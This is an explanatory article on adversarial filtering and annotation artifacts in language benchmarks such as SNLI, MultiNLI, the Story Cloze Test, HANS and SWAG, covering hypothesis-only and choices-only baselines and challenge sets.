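# Adversarial filtering and adversarial data collection in language benchmarks: SWAG, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI

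## Language inference and commonsense tests before 2018, and the clues annotators left in them

Adversarial filtering and adversarial data collection are two ways of building test sets for language models. Researchers turned to them after finding that models could score well on existing tests by picking up on the habits of the people who wrote the questions. In adversarial filtering, a test's builders repeatedly train a classifier on their questions and remove or replace whatever it gets right too easily. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with 113,000 multiple-choice questions, and *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated it with stronger models. In adversarial data collection, which *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used, people try to write examples that a particular model gets wrong but other people get right. "Adversarial" refers in both cases to a contest between a test's builders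 and a model.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognizing textual entailment in older papers, is the task of deciding how a sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a given text, the premise. The hypothesis is an entailment if it must be true given the premise, a contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it could be either true or false.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints a premise and three hypotheses from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The first hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", follows from the premise, since one woman and two men make three people. The second, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", is neutral, because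 the premise gives no reason for the sale. The third, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", contradicts the premise.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI because the existing hand-labeled sets were too small to train neural networks. The sets from the main series of entailment competitions held fewer than a thousand examples each, while SNLI has 570,152. Its premises are photo captions from an existing collection. To write the hypotheses, the team hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the sample answers "There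 are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

This protocol kept the three labels balanced, because every premise received one hypothesis per label. Using captions also meant that both sentences referred to the same scene, which removed an ambiguity that had caused problems in earlier datasets. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat.

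Bowman and colleagues checked the labels on about a tenth of the pairs by having four more workers label each one. A label chosen by at least three of the five people, including the pair's writer, became the gold label, the answer counted as correct. About 98% of the checked pairs had such a majority, and 58% were unanimous.

SNLI's captions describe only visible scenes in short, simple sentences. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore applied nearly the same protocol to ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in its training data, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. MultiNLI was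 much harder than SNLI for the models of the time. The best one they tried scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI, although human annotators agreed with the gold labels about 89% of the time on both. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still evaluates large language models on both corpora.

### Multiple-choice commonsense inference, and some confusing names

Much everyday inference is looser than entailment. People constantly guess what will probably happen next, and SWAG tests this by asking a model to pick the most likely continuation. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano." The gold answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the three wrong options, or distractors, she "is in the crowd, watching the dancers", "smiles with someone as the music plays" or "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". The gold answer is much more plausible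 than the distractors, but the premise does not entail it, since she might get up and leave.

SWAG stands for Situations With Adversarial Generations, so the name already includes the word "adversarial". A reader can take "Adversarial SWAG" to mean either SWAG or its successor, HellaSwag.

The abbreviation ANLI causes more confusion. It normally means Adversarial NLI, a three-label inference test like SNLI whose examples people wrote to make a model answer wrongly. But two months earlier, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, had published a different task called abductive NLI, or αNLI, with a dataset named ART. Each αNLI question has two observations and two candidate explanations, and the task is to choose the more plausible explanation. For instance, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess; a thief is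 a likely cause. Bhagavatula and colleagues also used adversarial filtering to build ART, so either dataset could be called adversarial. αNLI is still in use; *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes 400 of its questions in an evaluation of abductive reasoning. Anyone comparing "ANLI" scores can tell the tasks apart by checking whether there are three labels or two options.

### What a score means

Builders of such datasets divide them into a training portion for teaching the model, a validation (or development) portion for adjusting it, and a test portion for the final score. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 in each of the other two portions. SWAG has 73,000 training questions and 20,000 in each of the others. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption within a single portion so that no model could benefit from having seen a test premise during training. But the same workers wrote all three portions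 under the same instructions, so any habit of theirs that a model learns from the training data will also work on the test data.

A score should also be compared with a baseline. Blind guessing among *k* options scores 1/*k* on average, which is 25% on SWAG. Where some labels are more common than others, a better comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most frequent label. For SNLI that is 34.3%, barely above a third. Changing the labels can change this baseline a lot. In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, which raised SNLI's majority-class baseline to 66%. A simple program that counted the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other scored 71.9% on this version, only about 6 points above the baseline.

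The ceiling is usually a human baseline, which depends heavily on who the humans are and how many of them vote. On a sample of 100 SWAG questions, a single Mechanical Turk worker got 82.8%, a majority vote of five workers got 88%, and an "expert", the paper's first author, got 85%. A model scoring 86% would exceed human performance as measured by the single worker or the expert, but not by the majority vote.

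### The models

Six kinds of model recur in the history of these tests. A bag-of-words classifier treats a text as an unordered collection of words or short phrases and learns which of them go with which label. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence word by word, updating an internal state as it goes, so it takes account of word order. On SNLI, this at first improved accuracy surprisingly little. Bowman and colleagues got 75.3% by adding up word vectors and 77.6% with an LSTM. ELMo (2018) supplied other networks with word vectors that vary with the surrounding sentence, computed by LSTMs already trained on a large body of text.

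GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, is a transformer, a network that relates the words of a text to one another directly. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of books. Researchers then fine-tuned it for each test by training it further on the test's own training portion. Google's BERT, released later that year, is trained in the same two steps, but the first step is to fill in missing words using the context on both sides. Facebook's RoBERTa (2019) is BERT trained longer on more text.

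### The Story Cloze Test

The clearest early warning about human-written test questions came from the Story Cloze Test, which was built with unusual care. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues introduced it in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) to replace an older test of story knowledge, on which programs did very well by always guessing common events, such as somebody saying something. In the new test, a model gets the first four sentences of a story and must choose the right ending from two. In one story, Karen goes to a concert with her new college roommate and the show is thrilling. The right ending is that Karen and the roommate become good friends, and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

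The team began with about 49,000 five-sentence stories written by Mechanical Turk workers. It took 13,500 of them, cut off the last sentence and asked other workers to write one right and one wrong ending for each. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense when read alone. The same person wrote both, so differences between individual writers could not reveal which ending was right. Three more workers then rated every completed story for coherence, and the team kept only the 3,742 cases on which the raters were unanimous about both endings. This filter partly explains the human score of 100%.

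The best of nine automatic methods scored only 58.5%, against 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. One of the nine ignored the story and picked the ending that described the event with more web search hits, which scored 52%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that any model with a good score must have "some level of deeper story understanding".

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, showed that a simple classifier could often pick the right ending without seeing the story. They used logistic regression, and its inputs were the length of an ending, its four-character sequences, and its sequences of one to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech. They trained it on endings from the validation portion because the official training stories had no wrong endings. Judging endings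 one at a time, the classifier was right 64.5% of the time. The actual task was to choose between two endings, so when both received the same label, they flipped the one the classifier was less sure of. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best system at the time. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel published a neural model at about the same time that also used only the endings and did equally well.

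| Method | Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first ending | none | 51.3% |
| Best method of Mostafazadeh and colleagues | story and endings | 58.5% |
| Language model of Schwartz and colleagues | story and endings | 67.7% |
| Style classifier of Schwartz and colleagues | endings only | 72.4% |
| Neural model of Cai, Tu and Gimpel | endings only | 72.5% |
| Style classifier and language model together | story and endings | 75.2% |

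Schwartz and colleagues trained an LSTM language model on about 100,000 stories and used it to choose the ending with the higher ratio *p*(ending | story) / *p*(ending), which measures how much more probable the story makes that ending. This method is close to what the test's designers intended, but it scored lower than a classifier that had no access to the story.

Each clue was weak on its own, but a classifier can combine thousands of them. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings more often started with a name and ended with a common noun, and they used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and".

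Since the same person wrote both endings in each pair, Schwartz and colleagues attributed the difference to the task, arguing that people write differently when they are trying to be incoherent. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, the classifier distinguished the original last sentences of stories from the new right endings with 68.5% accuracy, although both were coherent. The original writers were finishing their own stories, while the writers of the new endings were finishing someone else's. Schwartz and colleagues also tried the classifier on COPA, an older commonsense test whose writers were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Its accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance. This may mean that better instructions help, but COPA is also much smaller, with 1,000 questions, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that its size could explain part of the result.

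The Story Cloze Test was difficult to repair. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, made a new version on which the former top model scored lower. Yet *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a stronger model, given only the endings, scored 69.1% on the new version and 80.6% on the old one. The revision had removed some of the clues but left many in place.

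### Annotation artifacts

Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts. These are patterns that the process of creating a dataset leaves behind, and they predict the gold answer without the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. An artifact need not make any single question faulty, and the wrong endings in Story Cloze really are wrong. But across the whole dataset, a feature that should be irrelevant, such as an ending's first word, correlates with the gold answer.

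SNLI and MultiNLI were open to the same problem, because their workers also wrote each kind of sentence to a different instruction. Among the bamboo-stick hypotheses, the entailed one replaces the woman and the two men with a vaguer "at least three people", the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction uses "not". Workers under time pressure repeatedly took such shortcuts. Williams and colleagues had already noticed one of them in MultiNLI, where 48% of the validation pairs containing a negation were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. They suspected that their models were using this pattern. They looked at one type of word at a time, whereas Gururangan and colleagues gave a bag-of-words classifier the whole hypothesis without the premise. The classifier labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

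## How to check whether a dataset can be solved without doing the task

A partial-input baseline is a model that researchers train and test with part of every question removed. The classifier that correctly labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs from the hypothesis alone is an example. For NLI, the usual form is this hypothesis-only baseline, which leaves out the premise. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" is true of a photo without some description of the photo. A model given only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than the majority-class baseline, unless the hypotheses contain clues to their labels.

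The check has five steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, and delete the rest from both the training and the test portion.
2. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training portion and score it on the reduced test portion.
3. Compare its score with the majority-class baseline.
4. If the score is higher, look for the words, sentence lengths or other features that explain the difference.
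5. Divide the test items into "easy" ones, which the partial-input model got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Then score ordinary models, which receive the whole input, on each group.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, stress that the check needs a new model trained on the partial input. An ordinary NLI model given blank premises may fail only because its training data had none, so its failure would be weak evidence that the dataset is free of shortcuts.

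Three groups ran the check on SNLI independently in early 2018. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reports 63.3% accuracy with naive Bayes, a simple method that weighs each word separately. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that also counts two-word sequences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0% with an LSTM. A year later, Feng and colleagues got only 70.1% with BERT. Naive Bayes came within seven points of that, so most of the signal must lie in individual words.

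On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against majority-class baselines of about 35%. The two scores are close even though the training data contains none of the mismatched genres. The clues it used therefore seem to come mainly from how the workers wrote, and much less from what the texts were about.

### Finding the words and lengths

To find the words behind these scores, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

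PMI(*word*, *label*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *label*) / ( *p*(*word*) × *p*(*label*) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. Unrelated pairs have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0.

In an invented training set of 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, "nobody" occurs in 300, of which 270 are contradictions, 15 are neutral and 15 are entailments. For contradiction, *p*(*word*, *label*) is 270/30,000, or 0.009. The word's own probability is 0.01 and the label's is 1/3, so the ratio is 2.7 and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.99. A word that occurs in only three hypotheses, all contradictions, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, so it would rank above "nobody" on almost no evidence. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this by adding 100 to every count. In this example, that lowers the ratio to 1.85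 for "nobody" (370 of 600 adjusted occurrences, against an expected third) and to 1.02 for the rare word.

In SNLI, the words most typical of entailment include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", which are safe generalizations of a beach, a guitar or a dog. Neutral hypotheses add details such as "tall" and "sad". Contradictions use "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing the activities shown in the photos. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. SNLI's instructions may explain some of these patterns, since their sample entailment used both "animals" and "outdoors".

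None of the five most typical contradiction words appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so searching for one or two suspicious words would have missed most of the problem. Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label. In their SNLI sample, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions.

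Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that workers often produced an entailment by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this overlap because it is not given the premise.

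### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three of the best NLI models of the time, the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), ESIM and DIIN, on complete pairs. They scored each model separately on the items fastText had labeled correctly and on the rest.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
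|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the easy and hard items. Two thirds of SNLI's items are easy, so DIIN's overall score should be 2/3 × 93.4 + 1/3 × 72.7 = 86.5, which matches the published figure. DIIN's overall score can therefore look good even though its score on the hard third, which is more informative, is 14 points lower.

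Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap between easy and hard items is consistent with that, but many easy items may also be simple inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and a model that used no shortcuts would do better on those too. DIIN's 72.7% on the hard items is also not a bad result. FastText scores zero on them by construction, so DIIN must have got most of them right by some other means.

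Tsuchiya made a similar split and found similar gaps for two LSTM models. One scored 87.8% on the easy items and 57.8% on the hard ones. Tsuchiya then replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. The model still got 66.0% of the easy items right, but only 33.7% of the hard ones, which is about chance level. In Tsuchiya's view, the model was predicting labels for the easy items from the hypotheses instead of doing inference. The experiment shows that the model learned the clues during ordinary training, but not how much it relies on them when the premise is available.

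Builders can delete the easy items, as the later AFLite algorithm does in repeated rounds, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that a single deletion can create new artifacts. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue that the answer is *not* contradiction. Deletion can also remove legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the clues across the labels, for instance by changing the instructions or by warning workers as they write if they overuse a strategy.

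### Does the problem come from asking people to write?

Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and grouped them by how the hypotheses were produced. In elicited datasets, people write a hypothesis to fit a given label. In judged datasets, the hypotheses come from programs or existing texts, and people only label the pairs. Recast datasets are converted automatically from data for another language task. The MultiNLI scores below are from the validation set, and the others are from the test set.

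| Dataset | Type | Approximate size | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
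| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. The relative gains were largest on the two elicited datasets, where it doubled the majority-class score on SNLI and raised MultiNLI's by more than half. But the four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer, and a classifier needs many examples to learn weak clues. The results therefore don't establish that elicitation is the cause or that judged data is mostly safe. Tsuchiya's comparison of SICK with SNLI has the same weakness, since SICK has 4,500 training pairs and SNLI has about 549,000. Naive Bayes did no better than the majority class on SICK, and Tsuchiya suggested that the difference from SNLI might arise because SICK's sentences come from rules applied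 to existing captions. SICK also contains clues, since Gururangan and colleagues point to a 2014 study by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier in which negation and word overlap were highly predictive of its labels.

Clues can also arise without any human writer, as they did in the recast datasets. A program made FN+ by replacing one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". The model apparently learned to detect bad grammar. In the samples of its answers that Poliak and colleagues inspected, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed.

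On SPR, the hypothesis-only model even beat the best published result for complete pairs, 86.6% to 80.6%. It could do so because general knowledge is enough to tell that a hypothesis such as "Experts were sentient" is true and one such as "The campaign was sentient" is false. Using general knowledge is legitimate, but many SPR items therefore do not test whether a model can draw a conclusion from a premise.

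### Habits of individual annotators

The clues so far are habits that many annotators share. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for the habits of individual annotators, which matter because a few people often write most of a dataset. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and on two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (school science) and CommonsenseQA. One of OpenBookQA's 84 annotators wrote 24% of its examples.

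Adding the writer's ID to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify prolific writers from their text. Its F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, but all below 0.5 for the top five in MultiNLI.

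Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from annotators who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of annotators they tried. Each annotator in these groups had written little, so the test sets were small, and the 23-point drop comes from fewer than 50 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

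A drop in accuracy on questions from new annotators could also mean that those annotators wrote harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and barely at all for MultiNLI. They recommend having different people write the training and test portions, which takes little extra work if it is planned before data collection starts.

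### Whether models use the clues

A high partial-input score shows that the data contains a clue to the answer. A different experiment is needed to test whether a model uses that clue when it sees the whole question. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a model trained on such data will use the clues if it has to answer without the context, but may still have learned to do the task properly.

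A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 70%, and one trained on complete pairs scored 91%. The researchers then took 300 test items that probably contained clues, because either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had got them right. They rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label, so that any clue in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong answer. One original premise has a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise she sits on an ox crossing the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis.

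The complete-pair RoBERTa model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A bag-of-words model with access to both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa was therefore clearly using the premise. But its average over the six changes was about 73%, well below its usual 91%, and Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of the errors to strong clues that overrode the new premise. The claim in their title that NLI models can ignore context "but they don't" is therefore a little too strong.

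### Datasets that pass the check and still contain clues

A low partial-input score is even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by building a version of SNLI with a ridiculous flaw that no partial-input baseline can find. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). Each combination stands for a label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
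|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the answer. If the text consists only of code words, a premise-only model and a hypothesis-only model both score at chance, but a model given both sentences can get 100% by memorizing the nine combinations.

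Real data has milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT model the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%. The gain amounts to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For example, the model learned that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction when the extra word is "camera", apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. A person could not judge the pair from one noun of the premise, so both models would count as partial-input baselines. A dataset builder who tried only the hypothesis-only model would have classed those items as hard.

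The result also depends on how strong the classifier is. Hypotheses in DPR repeat the whole premise with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." A reader with common sense could often tell from such a sentence alone whether the referent is right. The hypothesis-only model's 50% on DPR therefore reflects the limits of a 2018 LSTM trained on a few thousand examples, and a stronger model might well score higher.

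### Challenge sets

Another way to catch shortcuts is to guess which one a model might be using and write questions on which that shortcut fails. Researchers call a set of such questions a challenge set.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by changing a single word or short phrase. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts it. Crowd workers checked the 8,193 pairs. The team estimated that people score 94.1% on these pairs and 87.7% on the SNLI test set, yet three models trained on SNLI scored 22 to 33 points lower on the new pairs than on the SNLI test set. ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and DAM from 84.7% to 51.9%. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of word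 relations, lost only 5 points.

ESIM's accuracy depended on which word pairs appeared in its training data. It scored 40% on word pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction and 98.5% on those that had appeared in at least 100. It got 96% of the color swaps right and 3% of the planet swaps. These breakdowns are more informative than the overall scores, because about 87% of the set's sentence pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every model in the comparison. Glockner and colleagues say that the set should only supplement the ordinary test.

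HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has balanced labels and a more specific target. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were labeling a pair as entailment whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. In MultiNLI's training data this rule is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261. It is also a pattern across the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline could never have found it. HANS tests the rule and two narrower variants:

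- **Lexical overlap:** the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

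McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs from templates for each variant of the rule. Half are entailments, and the rule gives the wrong answer on the other half. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that corpus, but on HANS it got 95 to 99% of the entailments and only 4 to 16% of the non-entailments right. Three older models got 1 to 11% of the non-entailments right. BERT's average over all the pairs is about 55%, which looks like guessing unless entailments and non-entailments are scored separately.

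The humans made different mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both halves. This average excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

In a follow-up experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on both halves of HANS, while its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. BERT could evidently learn the distinctions, but MultiNLI had too few examples that required them. Some of the improvement was probably memorization of templates. When the extra training data left out entailments such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", therefore "The tourists supported the authors", BERT, which had seen similar sentences only as non-entailments, got none of them right.

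All these scores are for models from 2019 or earlier. Testing newer models would not remove the main limitation of a challenge set, which is that it can only reveal a shortcut somebody has already thought of.

### Choices-only and no-image tests since 2025

Many benchmarks for large language models are multiple choice. They can be checked with a choices-only test, the counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline, in which a model sees the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer several well-known benchmarks this way. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

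| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (school to professional exams) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

The classifier did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the new distractors. The classifier also reached 61% on another imitation of MMLU, written entirely by a language model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the problem worse, which is relevant to SWAG because a language model wrote all its distractors.

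Without fine-tuning, the same model scored only 23% from MMLU-Pro's options alone, so a dataset builder who only prompts a model may miss most of the clues. Chandak and colleagues would rather drop the options and use answer matching, in which a model answers in its own words and a second model checks that answer against the correct one.

Choices-only scores are harder to interpret for reasoning models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, without any special training. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements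 or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they guessed at the question for an ARC item and then answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the choices alone is not always a flaw, because inferring the hidden question takes knowledge and skill. They admit that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that some questions may have been in its training data. Reading the reasoning can still help a dataset builder repair an item. One question about demonstrating a heat-releasing reaction offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. This shortcut no longer worked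 after the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

For benchmarks with pictures, the usual check is to remove the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which covers college subjects, from text alone. It attributes this to wording that makes only one option plausible and to questions about facts that a language model has already learned. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates these two causes by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's test questions and testing it on the rest. This raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a spatial benchmark with questions made from templates, so its questions contain patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image,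 but the training helped little, so prior knowledge is the more likely explanation there.

Several 2026 benchmark papers include such tests as a routine check. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes one run without images and another without questions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions for each item: everything, no question, no image, and options only. The results vary widely. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a volume task whose scenes all had the same layout, while scores on some other tasks fell by up to 60 points. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model can recognize an unanswerable question, and in one of them the question text alone perfectly separated the answerable items from the unanswerable ones. Careful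 design can avoid this problem. For the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered six models' scores by between 34 and 61 points on the basic version of the questions.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the method to models that read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and judge where it went wrong. Besides a partial-input baseline, it uses an editing test like Srikanth and Rudinger's. The test moves a suspected clue elsewhere in the record and leaves the actual error in place. If the model's answer changes, the clue must be the cause.

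## How SWAG was built: filtering machine-written wrong answers against a classifier

A partial-input baseline can find clues in questions only after they are written. Zellers and colleagues used a similar check while building SWAG, replacing wrong answers until classifiers trained to recognize them by their style did little better than guessing. Roy Schwartz, one of SWAG's four authors, had worked on the studies of annotation artifacts in the Story Cloze Test and SNLI.

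The method needs far more wrong answers than people could write at a reasonable price, so a language model wrote them. This also avoided a problem in SNLI, where crowd workers wrote true and false sentences to order and their writing habits revealed many of the answers. But it created a new difference that a classifier could detect, between right answers written by people and wrong answers written by a machine.

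The number of wrong answers for each question shrinks at every stage:

| Stage | Wrong answers per question |
|---|---|
| The language model writes candidates | 1,023 |
| Adversarial filtering selects a set | 9 |
| A worker judges some of them alongside the real answer | 5 |
| The finished question includes | 3 |

### Right answers from video captions

Each question comes from two consecutive video captions, such as "The mixer creams the butter" and "Sugar is added to the mixing bowl." A parser, a program that identifies grammatical structure, splits the second caption into a noun phrase ("Sugar") and a verb phrase ("is added to the mixing bowl"). The first caption and the noun phrase form the context. The verb phrase is the real ending, which a model has to pick out from other verb phrases. Because the event came next in a video, the builders knew it was physically possible and didn't have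 to ask anyone to invent it. They used only the captions, not the videos.

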